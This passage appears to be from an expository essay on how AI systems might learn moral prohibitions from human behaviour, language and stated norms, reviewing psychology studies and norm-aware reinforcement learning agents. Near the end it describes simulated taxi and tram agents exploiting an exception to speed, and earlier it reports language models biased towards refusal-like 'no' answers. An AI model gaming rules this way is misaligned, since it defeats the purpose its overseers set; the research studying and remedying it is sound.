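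The aversion also depends on what an act feels like to perform. Stabbing someone feels very different from opening a valve at a waterworks, even if the valve releases a poison that kills thousands. An algorithm that learned only this physical reluctance could therefore learn to avoid fake knives without learning to avoid opening the valve.

### Acts people do not consider and values they will not trade

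People may never get as far as weighing some forbidden acts. In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman (2017) asked people to judge whether various events were possible, including some that were immoral but physically easy. People who had to answer quickly were more likely to call the immoral events impossible than people who had time to reflect. This fits the economists' model of limited attention and suggests that a limit of this kind, unlike Ruth's rule, can disappear with a few seconds' thought.

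Some people say they would refuse certain exchanges whatever they were offered in return. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) called such commitments protected values. For example, someone may say that no economic benefit could justify letting a species die out, which, taken literally, is a hard constraint.

These declarations are often less firm than they sound. Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that many people gave up a protected value after trying to think of counterexamples. A person who says she would never cut down an ancient forest may change her mind when she imagines that a tree in it could cure a deadly disease. Her first answer may have meant only that she couldn't think of a good enough reason to cut it down.

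People also have social reasons to make such declarations. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) described a hospital administrator who could spend a large sum on saving one boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants disapproved of spending the money on the other needs. They also thought less of an administrator who decided to save the boy after long deliberation than of one who quickly decided to save him. If people lose respect merely for considering certain exchanges, they have a reason to say they would never make them, whatever they would do in private.

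Evidence that people are attached to a rule is better when sympathy favours breaking it. Baron and Goodwin mention a dilemma about a witness who knows that a defendant is innocent. Because other witnesses are mistaken, telling the truth would get the defendant convicted, and the witness could prevent this only by breaking the law and keeping silent. People who thought the witness should testify also tended to refuse to cause harm in standard dilemmas. An attachment to rules can explain both answers, but pity for the victim can't easily do so, since testifying harms an innocent person.

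### When people think a rule may be broken

People recognise exceptions to everyday rules without having learned a list of them. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied the rule against jumping a queue. They analysed the answers of 301 people, each of whom read about a queue at either a deli, an airport or a bathroom. The 25 scenarios included a customer who had dropped his soup spoon and wanted a new one, a diabetic who urgently needed sugar, and someone who simply wanted a sandwich.

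Participants said whether going to the front of the queue was acceptable. They also estimated how much better or worse off it would make the person who did it and various people in the queue, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. Philosophers call this last test universalization. It belongs to contractualism, the view that right and wrong depend on what people could agree to. Contractualism offers another explanation of why people follow rules, besides the deontological and consequentialist ones.

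If everyone had applied a fixed rule against queue-jumping, nearly all the answers would have been "no". Awad and colleagues also considered a rule with an exception for people who don't want the main service, which would excuse the customer with the spoon but not the diabetic. This rule didn't account for the answers either, because acceptance varied by degrees from one scenario to the next.

The answers were most closely related to universalization. The worse people thought it would be if everyone in that situation went to the front, the less acceptable they found jumping the queue. Harm to the people waiting mattered too, but the benefit to the queue-jumper had no clear effect. Judgements about the airport also differed from those about the deli and the bathroom. Awad and colleagues conclude that people sometimes apply a rule quickly and sometimes think about its effects or about what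 everyone could accept.

The gradual change in acceptance is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Participants could answer only yes or no, so 60 per cent acceptance could mean that each person weighs several considerations, or that 60 per cent have a fixed rule that allows the exception and 40 per cent have one that doesn't. The theft rate in Bedford hid individual differences in the same way. The correlations could also arise if people first decided that an exception was acceptable and then gave estimates to match. Asking for the estimates before or after the judgement made no detectable difference, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

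Awad and colleagues turned their results into a three-layer model. It uses facts about the situation to estimate effects such as harm to the queue, then uses those estimates to predict the judgement. A direct link from the facts to the judgement represents quick rule-following. In the 2024 journal version of the study, they reported that the model matched people's judgements more closely than standard machine-learning methods did. This is evidence that the intermediate estimates help predict judgements about queues, but not that people estimate the effects before judging.

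Levine and colleagues (2024) extend the idea of agreement, suggesting that people decide whether someone may break a rule by imagining how a negotiation between those affected would turn out. People queuing at a deli would probably let a man who dropped his spoon go to the front for another, since this delays them by only a few seconds and any of them might drop one too. A constraint learner's data from the deli would show a few customers going to the front and most waiting. The data would not include the imagined negotiation, so the learner might treat these cases as random violations or learn a separate exception for each.

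### New rules against saving more lives

People have years of experience with familiar rules, so it is hard to know how much of the rules' force comes from the rules themselves. Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, taught people rules that they could not have encountered before. Participants read that kidnappers held two groups of hostages and would kill whichever group the participant didn't save. Each group appeared on the face of a die, with small figures of people inside the dots.

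In the training stage, the two groups were always equal in number. One die might have a few crowded dots and the other many sparse ones. For some participants, the "correct" choice was always the die with fewer dots, and for others it was always the die with more. The remaining participants received no feedback. After 30 choices, everyone made 20 more without feedback. In the first experiment, with 130 participants, people who had learned a rule kept following it.

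The second experiment had 240 participants. In the final 20 choices, the groups were unequal, so one option saved more lives. The table shows how often participants chose that option.

| Training | Fewer dots saves more people | More dots saves more people |
|---|---|---|
| Choose fewer dots | 96% | 67% |
| Choose more dots | 66% | 97% |
| No feedback | 89% | 85% |

People almost always followed their new rule when it saved more lives, but did so in only about a third of their choices when it saved fewer. Kusev and colleagues conclude that saving more people outweighs a recently learned rule.

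The same figures show that an arbitrary rule about dots considerably influenced people's choices. People whose rule conflicted with saving the larger group saved it about 20 percentage points less often than people who had received no feedback. Those who had followed the rule most consistently in training were the least likely to save the larger group later. This correlation suggests that the people who learned the rule best were the most inclined to keep following it, although Kusev and colleagues interpret it as a switch towards saving more lives.

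Participants' answers also varied widely when the rule and the numbers conflicted, so the average of two-thirds probably combines some people who abandoned the rule with others who stuck to it. As Kusev and colleagues acknowledge, real moral rules usually have a meaning that people understand, such as protecting the environment from litter. A rule about dots has no purpose to weigh against saving lives. The experiment therefore shows how easily people give up a pointless rule, but they may not give up a rule against killing as easily.

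### From answers to conduct

A constraint learner could use people's answers to designed questions as well as film of their behaviour. But asking a customer about an unguarded watch can make her think of stealing it for the first time. The question then changes what the observer wanted to measure, so the learner would need data on how she behaved before anyone asked.

People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. In two of the CNI studies, some participants judged whether an act was acceptable and others said whether they would do it. The second question raised *I* from 0.48 to 0.61 in one study and from 0.44 to 0.58 in the other. People were more reluctant to say they would act than to approve of acting, so an algorithm that learned Ruth's limits from her judgements of other people might expect her to do things she would refuse.

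What people say they would do can differ from what they actually do. In *Of mice, men, and trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn and colleagues had participants choose between letting five mice receive a painful electric shock and pressing a button to shock one mouse instead. Participants did not know that the shocks were fake. About 16 per cent declined to press the button, whereas 34 per cent of people who only imagined the situation said they would decline. Participants' answers to a set of written dilemmas also did not predict what they did with the mice.

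An algorithm that used people's answers about the imagined scenario to predict their behaviour in this experiment would have predicted about twice as many refusals as occurred. The experiment concerns a shock to a mouse, so it doesn't show how much people's answers about killing a person differ from what they would do, and nobody can ethically run that test.

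## Learning prohibitions from language and moral judgement

People can learn that poisoning the water supply is forbidden without observing how anyone behaves at a waterworks. A child can hear it from a parent, and an engineer can read it in her workplace's rules. People can also state a rule against an act that they have never seen anyone commit or even want to commit.

Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much such a statement is worth. If what people say and what they do are independent pieces of evidence about a prohibition, then

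odds after = odds before × *P*(statement | forbidden) / *P*(statement | permitted) × 1 / (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The last factor is the likelihood ratio from film of *N* people who never perform the act, where *p* is the expected rate. For poisoning the water, film of 500 shoppers gave a ratio of only 1.0005. If people are 20 times as likely to call an act forbidden when their society forbids it as when it doesn't, a single statement multiplies the odds that the act is forbidden by 20. Getting the same ratio from film would take about three million shoppers. The strength of a statement as evidence depends on how honest and well informed the speaker is, but not on how tempting the act is. Hearing a slogan a thousand times adds little to hearing it once if everyone is repeating the same source.

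People can also state exceptions and reasons. The waterworks might have a rule that nobody may add chlorine to the water unless the duty chemist has approved the dose, because too much would poison people. Film of the plant would show engineers adding chlorine on some days and not on others. The exception explains the difference, and a new engineer can infer from the reason that other poisons are also forbidden, even though the rule doesn't mention them.

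### Is language necessary?

LaCroix makes the stronger claim that robust value alignment, whether between two people or between a person and a machine, requires language. LaCroix starts from the principal-agent problem, which can arise when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act on its behalf. A customer who orders groceries online wants fresh food, but the grocer may want to get rid of food that is about to expire, and the customer can't watch the grocer choose. LaCroix cites the economists Laffont and Martimort, who point out that if neither side had private information, the principal could write a contract that controlled the agent perfectly, even if they wanted different things.

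According to LaCroix, aligning a machine with human values has the same structure, so it is mainly a problem of unequal information. Solving it requires a way to pass information from one party to the other, and more complex information needs a richer channel. LaCroix considers language uniquely rich and concludes that aligning a machine with sufficiently complex values requires it.

The richness comes largely from compositionality: the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. This lets people produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences from a limited vocabulary. In the simplest cases, such as "cute dog", the phrase refers to things that are both cute and dogs. LaCroix means a stronger kind, in which function words change what the other words contribute. Without function words such as "not" and "unless", it would be hard to state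 a prohibition with exceptions.

LaCroix concludes only that language is necessary for robust alignment. It isn't sufficient, since a mechanic who invents faults in a customer's car also uses language. The most doubtful step is the claim that no other channel would be rich enough, because conduct also carries information. Enough film of people resisting temptation could teach a rule against theft without words. LaCroix could reply that this rule is simple and that the claim concerns complex values. But if "robust" alignment just means alignment too complex to achieve without language, the claim is true by definition. The argument is more convincing as a practical one. To learn the chlorine rule from film, an algorithm would need examples of many combinations of dose, approval and emergency, and nobody is likely to have them.

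### Lessons from a comic strip

*Goofus & Gallant* is a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. It shows two characters in everyday situations, where Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus doesn't. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used the strip to train algorithms to distinguish normative behaviour, which conforms to a society's expectations, from non-normative behaviour. They used stories partly because people find it hard to demonstrate *not* doing something.

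They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the characters' names with pronouns. They labelled everything Gallant did as normative and everything Goofus did as non-normative, then trained the algorithms on half the sentences and tested them on the rest. The best classifier, built on an early language model called BERT, gave the right label 90.8 per cent of the time. Without training on the comic, BERT scored 61.4 per cent. Twenty people who tried the same task scored 81.8 per cent.

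The comic's writers had determined the right answers, and the classifier had trained on nearly 700 of their sentences, so it may have outscored people partly by learning the writers' style. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that it was better at telling right from wrong.

Frazier and colleagues also tested the classifier on plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for writers, and on summaries of science-fiction stories. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) reports that the classifier was 83 per cent accurate on one collection and 85 per cent on the other without further training. This is good evidence that what it learned applies beyond children's chores and playgrounds.

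These were relatively easy cases, however. Five people had labelled each sentence, and the researchers dropped those on which the labellers disagreed too much, leaving 555 of 900 sentences from *Plotto* and 445 of 800 from the science-fiction summaries. The researchers also asked the labellers to consider whether the behaviour was surprising in its context, so the labels partly measure what is usual. An unusual act of kindness, for example, may be more surprising than a murder committed by a villain.

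The classifier's two categories don't separate morals from manners either. Goofus might interrupt a teammate in one strip and hit him in another, and both acts would get the same label. Turiel's questions about authority and place could distinguish the two acts, but the comic doesn't include those questions.

### From labels to conduct

Al Nahian and colleagues used the classifier to guide reinforcement learning agents in three small text-based games. In one, the agent is a superhero who has to stop a bank robbery. The quickest way is to beat an informant and shoot the robber. A longer way involves doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender. An agent that learned only from the game's rewards would probably take the shorter, violent route.

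The simplest remedy would be to add a reward for normative behaviour to the task reward, but the two are hard to balance, and the agent can end up neither behaving well nor completing the task. Al Nahian and colleagues had more success with policy shaping, in which the agent learns from the task reward but uses the classifier's scores to re-rank its possible actions at every step. They report that these agents could complete their tasks and performed more normative and altruistic actions than agents trained on the task alone.

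This approach depends on how someone describes each action. Al Nahian and colleagues recognised that wording could affect the classifier's output, so they had 50 online workers write the descriptions. In a real shop, somebody would first have to describe the film in words. "She took the honey home without paying" and "she helped herself to some honey" could describe the same event, and a classifier might label only one of them acceptable.

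Later researchers used larger language models to restrict an agent's actions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes one such agent, GALAD, which also played text-based games. Language models trained on social common sense limited its choices to socially beneficial actions. GALAD reduced harmful behaviour by 25 per cent and improved task performance by 4 per cent compared with existing methods.

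### Asking language models for judgements

Researchers can now ask a chatbot whether an act is wrong. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. The models' answers were more altruistic than people's when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and favoured inaction more strongly when a moral rule conflicted with a better overall outcome.

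In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so they could give opposite advice when asked whether to act and whether to refrain. People did not show this tendency. The researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots and concluded that this training probably caused both biases.

A learner that treated these answers as a summary of human morality would draw too sharp a line between doing and allowing. It might also infer a rule against harm when the models were only biased towards inaction or the word "no". The CNI model's separate versions of each dilemma could help to distinguish these explanations. The models tested are now at least one generation old, so the results don't show whether current models have the same biases. But they do show that a model trained on a great deal of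 human writing can still make judgements that differ from people's.

### A taxi with advisers

Alcaraz describes π-NoCCHIO, a system that combines explicit norms with learning by trial and error. A reinforcement learning agent pursues its reward, and a separate component checks whether the agent has violated a norm. He named the system after Pinocchio, with the agent as the puppet and the checking component as the cricket who gives him moral advice.

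The norms come from stakeholders, the people and organisations with an interest in what the agent does. For a self-driving taxi, the stakeholders might include the taxi company and the police. Each stakeholder has an avatar, a program that represents them and contains the arguments they consider relevant. Alcaraz leaves the designer to choose how to obtain the norms, and reviews methods that extract them from laws, contracts, conversations or observed behaviour. He notes that prohibitions can be hard to find by observation when everyone obeys them.

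Extracting norms from text is also prone to error. Alcaraz mentions a tool that looks for norms in programmers' bug reports with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74, so about a quarter of the norms it reported were mistakes, and it missed about a quarter of the real ones. In his own tests of the taxi, Alcaraz wrote the norms by hand.

One norm forbids stopping on the road. The system represents exceptions as arguments that attack the norm, and other arguments can attack the exceptions. For example, the taxi company argues that taxis may stop to pick up passengers, and the police reply that this exception doesn't apply if there is a parking space nearby. The system accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if every attacker is defeated by an argument the system has already accepted. When a taxi stops on the road beside an almost empty car park, nothing attacks the police's argument,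 so the system accepts it. That argument defeats the exception for taxis, so the norm applies and the system records a violation.

During training, the agent learns two estimates for each action *a* in each state *s*. *Q*ᴿ(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward after the action, and *Q*ⱽ(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of violations, written as a negative number. Alcaraz gives the example of a taxi approaching a customer in a city with a 50 km/h speed limit.

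| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent first discards every action that doesn't minimise violations, which leaves the two legal speeds. It then chooses the one with the higher reward, 50 km/h. It would make the same choice even if the reward for stopping on the road were raised to a million. Similarly, Ruth would not steal the watch however much it was worth. Alcaraz also tested a more flexible version that tolerates a set number of expected violations in exchange for more reward.

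The agent only partly resembles Ruth, because it minimises its violations over the whole journey. It would break a norm now to avoid breaking two later, which some deontologists think is wrong. The basic version also counts every violation equally, so an illegal stop is as bad as running somebody over if each breaks one norm. Designers can weight or rank the norms, but they must then decide which matter most.

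In a simulated town of 100 squares, the taxi learned to collect and deliver its passenger without violating any of its three norms. It earned 77 of the 79 points it could have earned legally. Designers can remove the avatars after training, since the agent has learned what to expect from each action. This keeps the stakeholders' arguments private, and investigators can reconnect the avatars if there is an accident.

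### What observed behaviour still adds

People who state a rule seldom list all its exceptions. Arnold and colleagues criticised learning ethics by inverse reinforcement learning alone and proposed combining it with explicit norms. In Alcaraz's similar approach, the designer starts with a known norm, and an algorithm called ARIA tries to learn its exceptions from records of what people did in different situations.

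ARIA builds a graph of arguments like the one for the taxi. It adds attacks one at a time and looks for the graph with the lowest score, where

score = number of wrong predictions + number of attacks / (number of possible arguments)².

The last term is always less than 1, so in ARIA, simplicity decides between two graphs only when they make the same number of mistakes. This avoids one problem with the size penalties in constraint inference, which can remove a real rule because the rule explains too few cases. But it also increases the risk of adding a false exception to explain one odd decision.

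Alcaraz tested ARIA mostly on standard datasets on subjects such as flowers, wine and medical diagnoses. The test closest to morality used 200 decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. ARIA's graph predicted 98.4 per cent of the test decisions correctly. In one example, it favours sparing two people crossing the road legally over five crossing illegally.

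This looks like a rule that takes priority over the number of lives, but the graph can't show whether participants had a hard constraint or would have changed their minds to save enough lives. The dataset recorded only whether one group was larger than, smaller than or the same size as the other, so the graph would give the same answer if 500 people were crossing illegally, whatever the participants would have said. The data also consist of answers about imaginary accidents, so the test doesn't show that ARIA can learn moral exceptions from conduct.

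Learning from conduct is also difficult because people break rules that they accept. If drivers often speed when they are late, ARIA may treat lateness as an exception to the speed limit, even though the drivers might admit that they were doing wrong. Their words can help, since someone who believes in an exception will usually defend it openly, while someone who has broken a rule is more likely to apologise or make excuses.

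Conduct can in turn show which stated rules people do not take seriously. A taxi company may tell its drivers never to speed and then dismiss those who arrive late. When words and conduct conflict, how people respond to violations may be better evidence than either. Even a rule that people both state and enforce may be unjust, as segregation in the dining rooms was.

A person who breaks a rule for good reason may also still owe something to whoever is affected. Suppose a man breaks a promise to meet a friend because he has to take an injured stranger to hospital. If the rule about promises has an exception for emergencies, he has done nothing wrong. But if the duty to help merely outweighed his promise, he may still owe his friend an apology. Alcaraz's system records no violation when an exception applies, and he doubts that an algorithm could easily distinguish the two cases without more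 expert knowledge.

Alcaraz cites a study which found that people expect humans and artificial agents to follow different moral standards. This is another reason not to copy human standards directly. Researchers can ask people what they would accept from a self-driving taxi, which film of human drivers can't show.

### When the sources disagree

The comic presents one society's view of good behaviour. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier models Western, specifically American, values, and they suggest training on similar material from other cultures. This would produce a classifier for each culture, but it wouldn't settle what a machine should do when it serves people from several.

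Alcaraz's system lets stakeholders with different views contribute to the same graph. This is better than a simple vote, because one stakeholder may know something that defeats another's argument. The police, for instance, can point out the parking space. If two arguments attack each other and neither wins, the system uses a ranking of the stakeholders. Someone has to choose that ranking, and the method makes this choice explicit but doesn't provide a fair way to make it.

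If the ranking doesn't resolve the conflict either, the system drops the norm and records no violation. This default amounts to natural liberty, which is reasonable for a disputed rule about parking but dangerous for one about poison. A designer could reverse the default where the possible harm is great, but would first have to specify which harms are great.

### The letter and the spirit

In another version of the taxi test, Alcaraz removed the penalty for waiting while the taxi was empty. One norm forbade speeding unless the taxi was running late, and the system counted any taxi with a passenger in the evening as late. The taxi learned to wait until evening so that it could speed, and it earned the maximum possible reward without violating any norm.

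Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, in which an agent obeys the letter of a norm but exploits an exception to defeat its purpose. People do it too. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, some adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed outside.

Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), argue that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm. They think that purely data-driven methods such as reinforcement learning cannot capture it well enough for robots that interact with people, and that learning it requires common-sense reasoning as well as data. The waiting taxi supports their view of rigid interpretation, since it followed every explicit norm it had.

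Alcaraz addresses this by making the agent track whether it caused the exception itself. The agent counts as responsible if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. It first minimises violations, then avoids using exceptions it is responsible for, and only then considers its reward. More elaborate versions also look for a way to reach the goal without an exception, and allow for an agent that triggered an exception while pursuing a different legitimate goal.

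Alcaraz tested the versions on six small problems. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule, so it can gain by waiting for more passengers until it is late and then speeding. An agent that simply maximised its reward behaved correctly in one of the six problems. The basic remedy succeeded in four, one more elaborate version in five, and another in all six. These results show that the remedy can work, but Alcaraz designed the problems and decided which behaviour was correct, and the outcome of every action was certain.

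Observed behaviour could also help. Alcaraz points out that an agent that learns from demonstrations should not pick up norm avoidance if the demonstrators don't practise it. If human taxi drivers could profit by waiting until evening and never do, their restraint is evidence that the exception isn't meant to be used that way. The strength of this evidence again depends on how tempting the loophole is, so it would be weak for loopholes that few drivers have noticed or could use.

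A system can identify who caused an exception without knowing what the norm is for. In another of Alcaraz's problems, a car may drive on the pavement if something blocks the road and there is no other route. The correct behaviour is to do so, because the car didn't cause the obstruction. If the pavement were full of children, most people would expect the car to wait, even if nobody had written a rule about children. A designer could add that rule, and then others for wheelchairs and market stalls. Or someone could explain that cars must keep off the pavement because people walk there, but the car would need common sense to work out what follows from that.
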